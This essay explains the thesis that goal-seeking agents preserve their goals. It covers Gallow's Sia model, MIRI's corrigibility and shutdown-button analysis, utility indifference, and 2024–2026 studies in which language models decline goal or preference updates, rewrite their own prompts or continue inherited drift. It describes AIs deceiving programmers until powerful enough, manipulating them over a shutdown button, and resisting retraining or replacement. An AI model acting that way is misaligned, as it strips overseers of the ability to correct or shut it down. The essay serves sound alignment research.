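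The timing problem affects the Arbital thesis much less. Yudkowsky is describing what an agent that chooses by expected outcomes will do, so he doesn't need to assume that doing otherwise would be irrational. The same is true of the argument in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that a pure maximizer will never choose an action it expects to alter its utility function. "Never" is too strong, since a maximizer might plausibly give in to a threat, as in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to adopt another goal. But even if everything Southan and colleagues say about Marian is true, the paperclip maximizer would still turn down its engineers' rewrite.

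Even a maximizer needn't keep every part of its goal. Suppose its goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone, and no action it can still take would produce more paperclips by killing someone. It could then drop the clause about killing, since it would act the same way without the clause. Dropping it is harmless only if the agent is right about which actions it will ever be able to take.

The objection limits how widely the thesis applies. To conclude that a very intelligent system will protect its goal, one also has to know that it judges the whole future by the goal it has now. A commenter argued that AI systems probably will do this, because people roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it assumes a superintelligence will resemble minds we already know, an assumption Omohundro and Bostrom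 wanted to avoid.

### If desires were chosen at random

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites Southan and colleagues and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow as critics of instrumental convergence. But Gallow partly agrees with Bostrom about goal preservation. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would probably do if we knew nothing about her desires.

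Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her better. The numbers are random, with the same average for every world, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, however different their consequences.

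The odds change when Sia makes one choice now and another later. Suppose she can keep or change her desires, and will then choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will choose *a*. If she cares only about the prizes, there is an even chance that she prefers *a* now, in which case changing makes no difference to her. Otherwise she prefers *b* and wants to keep her desires, so she has no positive reason to change in either case.

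Gallow then lets Sia care about the change itself, so that getting *a* with new desires may be better or worse for her than getting *a* with her old ones. If she changes her desires, she gets *a*, whereas if she keeps them, she gets whichever of *a* and *b* she prefers. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the values she assigns to the three possible outcomes come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is two-thirds. With nine prizes, and new desires that still lead to one particular prize, it would be nine-tenths. Keeping her desires benefits Sia because she will later choose as she would now, and this benefit grows with the number of options.

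In some decisions, an agent serves its current goal better by giving it up. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button gives her the goal of pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button gives her the goal of pressing the left. She can keep her present goal only by never pressing the left button, which would mean failing completely at that goal.

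Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that most agents would pursue, and finds no similar bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. But Gallow shows only that Sia is more likely to keep her desires than change them "in a great many decisions". Gallow has no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so the two-thirds figure isn't the probability that a real superintelligence would keep its goals.

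A LessWrong commenter objected that the simplest of these models leave out what matters, because instrumental convergence is about putting oneself in a better position for later choices and these models contain only one choice. Gallow replied that the one-off cases introduce the main ideas, which the paper then extends to sequences of choices. The objection has little force against the result on desire preservation, which comes from a sequence of choices.

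Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few of them try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failing. Keeping a goal can have drawbacks too. If Marian's button were a day's walk away, she might reasonably spend the day painting and hope to stay interested. An agent with several goals may also find that protecting one makes the others harder to achieve. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a similar point about survival, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together.

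Gallow assumes that Sia, the agent in the model, judges every future by the desires she has when she chooses, so the result doesn't settle the dispute with Southan and colleagues. Under that assumption, Gallow shows that a bias toward keeping her current desires doesn't depend on picking a convenient goal such as maximizing paperclips.

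## How MIRI's alignment arguments use the thesis, and whether AI systems fit it

If agents that choose by outcomes tend to keep whatever goals they have, the goals they start with matter a great deal. MIRI's researchers conclude that an AI with a wrong goal won't correct it just by getting smarter, and that it will resist people who try to correct it.

### Mistakes that don't correct themselves

A self-improving AI might play poker badly, have trouble understanding general relativity and crash when it sees a picture of a dolphin. Yudkowsky expects all three problems to go away as the AI gets better at understanding the world, without any special effort from its designers. He doesn't expect the same if the problem is that the AI wants paperclips instead of human flourishing. A paperclip maximizer with false beliefs about gravity will build machines that fail, so it has a reason to correct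 those beliefs. It has no such reason to change its goal, because wanting paperclips doesn't lead it to make fewer of them.

Learning more doesn't correct an AI's preferences, because it can know exactly what its makers wanted and still not want it. Yudkowsky adds that a concept that depends on value judgments may have no simple description, even for an AI that knows a great deal about its environment. The designers have to supply the information about those values separately.

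He thinks decision theories work the same way. A causal decision theorist would rewrite itself before facing Newcomb's Problem, but the decision theory it ended up with would not necessarily be the best one. It would probably adopt what researchers call "son of CDT", which differs from updateless decision theory, though both seem to be stable. An AI that starts with a bad decision theory could therefore settle on another bad one.

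Yudkowsky also applies the thesis to prior probabilities, which an agent assigns before seeing any evidence. An agent judges a replacement prior by the results it expects, and it uses its current prior to predict those results. This could preserve a weakness for Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands money in return for a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth the price. The comparison with goals is looser because agents with different priors often come to agree as evidence accumulates. It holds best for questions that evidence may never settle, such as whether the mugger's promise is true.

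In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that these features won't fix themselves, but he proposed building a system that defers to human judgment, including about its own decision theory and priors, rather than working out the right settings and building them in. He found deference much more promising because the techniques it needs already seem necessary for getting an AI to defer about values. He also doubted that the system's temporary settings would lead to disaster before people could improve them. In the "act-based" agents he favored, which, roughly speaking, choose each action by whether people would approve of it, problems like blackmail and Pascal's Mugging don't seem to come up.

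The thesis doesn't count against this plan, since an AI that really wanted to defer would keep wanting to. But a slightly wrong version of that preference might be just as stable.

### Why an AI would resist correction

In 2001, Yudkowsky found it reassuring that an AI would have reasons to guard its goals, because he was designing one with good goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an AI with bad goals. Suppose the AI maximizes a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximize a different function, U*. By default, it has a reason to stop them from replacing U with U*. It may even have a reason to pretend that it already maximizes U* until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

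Soares and colleagues reject obvious fixes such as penalizing deception, because a penalty gives the AI a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an AI that never has an incentive to mislead people.

Making the AI uncertain about its utility function isn't enough either. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction, assuming they can always stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist being turned off, because that would stop it from drugging them. The kind of AI Christiano proposes would therefore have to defer to people about both what they want and how it learns what they want.

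Soares and colleagues study a simple version of the problem, in which an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They look for a utility function that makes the agent shut down after a press and gives it no reason to prevent a press or cause one. The agent should also build only successors that obey the button, and it should pursue its normal goal unless the button is pressed.

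The natural approach is to have the agent maximize its normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and a second function that rewards shutting down if somebody does. The agent's incentive to manipulate the programmers then depends on how much a shutdown is worth. For example, suppose normal operation is worth 10, a shutdown after a press is worth *c*, and the programmers will press with probability 0.5. The agent can change this probability by manipulating them, but doing so lowers the value of normal operation to 9.

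| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c* |
| Talks them out of pressing | 0.1 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c* |
| Provokes them into pressing | 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c* |

If *c* is below 7.75, the agent does best by talking them out of pressing the button. If *c* is above 10.25, it does best by provoking them into pressing it, and it might do something harmful to make sure they do. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general when such manipulative actions are available. The less utility the agent loses by manipulating people, the closer *c* has to be to 10, the value of normal operation, to avoid both failures. At exactly 10, the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to influence them.

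Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference extends this idea by compensating the agent for whatever it loses when somebody presses the button. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working, since it loses nothing if the button breaks. The compensation is also hard to define. The LessWrong wiki page *Utility indifference* describes a version that subtracts the maximum utility the agent could achieve after the press. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found an argument against this version, and the page's rule of thumb is never to put a negative sign in front of a utility function. In 2015, Soares and colleagues could not show that any proposal met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

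More recent proposals try to remove the incentive to prevent goal updates. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs a corrigible version of nearly any goal. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates to its goal at no cost, so actually preventing them gains it nothing. It also pursues this target myopically, without planning for later rewards. The construction avoids the thesis's conclusion by dropping one of its conditions, that the agent judges the whole future by its present goal. Hudson produced corrigible behavior in simple grid-based simulations and, by changing the prompts, in language models.

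*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) instead proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. In one of its training examples, an agent considers learning its principal's language so that the principal can correct it in words. As with Christiano's plan, reflective stability helps the designers only if they get the goal exactly right.

### Whether a capable AI cares only about outcomes

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to language models. They consider an AI that people have trained not to resist modification and then made smarter than humans. They think it very unlikely that this training would last, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason not to let that goal change, and a habit of accepting changes therefore gets in the way of whatever else the AI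 wants.

Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, makes a more general version of this argument. A highly capable mind keeps gaining knowledge that changes it deeply, while strong goals push on every part of it. Under that pressure, a feature of the mind lasts only if something about it makes it last. According to the thesis, an outcome-based goal has this property because the agent acts to protect it, but an isolated constraint may not.

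These arguments assume that the AI has strong goals about the future. In the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes that a safe AI must have strong goals about the future that people would be happy to see it pursue to the extreme. He takes the concern seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs capable enough to help with safety research but well short of the most powerful imaginable.

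In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) takes a view closer to Yudkowsky's. He expects future AIs to get their desires from reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, and to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. But he thinks they could also have preferences about things other than final outcomes. In the comments, he contrasts two AIs. One wants him to end up with power, so its best plan may be to imprison him somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can and hand it over later. The other wants him to hold power continuously, so it would presumably let him correct it.

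Byrnes originally wrote that Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI to care only about future outcomes, and that this explains why Yudkowsky considers corrigibility "anti-natural". Jeremy Gillen, a researcher who had read a draft of the post, objected that Yudkowsky never says this. Byrnes wasn't convinced, but he added a caveat.

Another of Gillen's objections concerns successors. An AI that wants more human lives will build a successor that wants this too, but an AI that is only averse to committing murder itself won't necessarily build a successor with the same aversion. Gillen compares this to disgust at picking up insects. A person with that disgust may be happy to find someone, or build something, to do the job for them, and might agree to lose the disgust if it got in the way of other goals.

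Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, thought disgust was a poor comparison. He argued that if you truly value integrity and your employer asks you to build a successor that has it, you will either try to build one or admit that you wouldn't do the job faithfully. He also found it bizarre that someone would preserve a rule in their future self but not pass it on to a successor, because a future self is a kind of successor. Gillen accepted that an AI with this sort of loyalty to the people instructing it would pass on its principles, but said nobody knows how to build loyalty that survives large increases in intelligence.

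A third commenter wanted Byrnes to specify how an AI would trade off its preferences against one another. If it used one utility function in some situations and a second in others, then while using the first it would have a reason to rewrite its code so that it never switched to the second. The agent with the shutdown button has the same problem.

Gillen and Byrnes largely agree about the AI that wants people to keep their power. Its preference is about the world, not its own conduct, so a successor can serve it equally well, and Gillen would still call it consequentialist. Everitt and colleagues' model also allows such preferences, because it makes utility depend on the whole history so far. The thesis therefore gives no reason to think that such an AI would abandon its preference, though it does give a reason to worry about rules that apply only to an AI's own conduct when the AI also has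 strong goals that those rules obstruct.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

Byrnes doubts that today's language models choose actions by their expected outcomes, as the thesis requires. He thinks a language model does skillful things mainly because a person would have written something similar in that situation, though he thinks this is becoming less true as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. If he is right, a model's attitude toward its own goals may come mostly from the text it was trained on.

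The newest study of models changing themselves is *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026). Stroganov let six models, most of them from 2025, rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it, tried again or declared that it was finished. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing in all six models' prompts, and they persisted through a run of 101 rewrites.

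This resembles goal preservation, but the models changed only their prompts, not the trained network underneath. That network may have written "honesty" into each new prompt just because it tends to write such things. Nobody offered the models a different set of values, so this doesn't show whether they would refuse one.

The study offers better evidence about skill at self-modification, which an agent needs to keep its goals through many changes. Stroganov had models compare answers produced under an old prompt and its replacement, without telling them which was which. The judging model used the old prompt, so it was applying its earlier standards. GPT-4o had adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, but in 20 comparisons it never consistently preferred either answer. GPT-5.1 preferred the old prompt's answer eight times and the new one's three times, out of 18. It had approved successors that were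 worse by its own standards without noticing. Claude Opus 4.5 was more cautious, discarding 72% of its drafts and choosing to stop in every run.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, directly asked models about changes to their goals. In one scenario, an AI that checks records must approve or decline an update that would replace its objective with another. Both objectives meet the team's requirements, and the operator leaves the decision to the AI. Five models declined in 31% to 97% of the answers that gave a decision. When the update would replace their preferences instead, they declined in 92% to 100%, though one of the five usually refused to answer.

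Hao and Ho then trained copies of these models to identify with different things. They report that models trained to identify with their objective became 8 percentage points more likely to refuse a new one, and that models trained to identify with their preferences became 24 points more likely to refuse new preferences. But the model-by-model figures in their appendix average to almost no change for objectives and a fall from 97% to 91% for preferences. The effect of this training on resistance to goal changes is therefore unclear.

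Another of Hao and Ho's results fits the thesis better. When they proposed shutting a model down and giving its work to an identical system, the models trained to identify with their objective approved 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the original models. An agent that cares about its goal, and not about which copy pursues it, should approve such a replacement.

When asked to configure their own successors, the original models passed on their current preferences in 98% of answers. But when Hao and Ho asked three of the models to configure a successor for an unrelated system, the models mostly passed on that system's preferences too. A paperclip maximizer has no reason to protect an unrelated system's goals, so the models may simply tend to leave things as they are. Every choice was also hypothetical, so the models' own preferences were never at stake.

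In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages urged them to care about emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. The researchers then had the newer models take over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from that goal, with the record of its decisions in view. Several of them continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the different versions of the test.

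An agent that judged actions by a fixed goal would treat that record as information about what had gone wrong. Models that continue the recorded behavior seem to be copying a pattern, as Byrnes would expect. The thesis doesn't rule this out, because it concerns changes that an agent considers and decides on, and these models never chose to give up profit. The profit goal also came from a prompt. When Menon and colleagues edited the prompt partway through a run to ask for low emissions, the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. If these models' real goal is to follow their instructions, switching preserved it.

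*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models want stable values. The researchers described to a model possible futures in which one of its preferences had reversed, and measured whether the model disliked a reversal more when the preference was stronger. Larger models were more opposed to losing their strong preferences. The thesis predicts this if larger models better understand how their values affect what happens, but it would also happen if larger models gave more consistent answers. The researchers note that their results don't show models actively resisting changes.

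The earlier paper *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* describes how models that behave well without having thought much about why might lose their values as they improve. Such a model might step back from a task, consider what would happen if its priorities were different, and end up abandoning the priorities that made it safe. In preliminary tests on models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, more capable models tended to step back in this way more often and to have less stable preferences. This result and the one in *Utility Engineering* could both be true, since a model can dislike the thought of its values changing and still have values that shift from one situation to the next.

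Experiments published in 2024 found that a Claude model sometimes acted to keep its values when it believed that training would change them. *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, from the resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that well-informed people had predicted this since the 2000s. A commenter complained that MIRI's supporters treat such results as confirmation but dismiss well-behaved models by saying that language models are too stupid to count. The complaint is fair, because if a model isn't consequentialist enough for its cooperation to be evidence against the thesis, its resistance may be imitation too. A better test would be to tell the model that changing its values won't affect anything it later does. An agent protecting its goals for the sake of outcomes would then have no reason to resist, while a model repeating what it had read about AIs might resist anyway.
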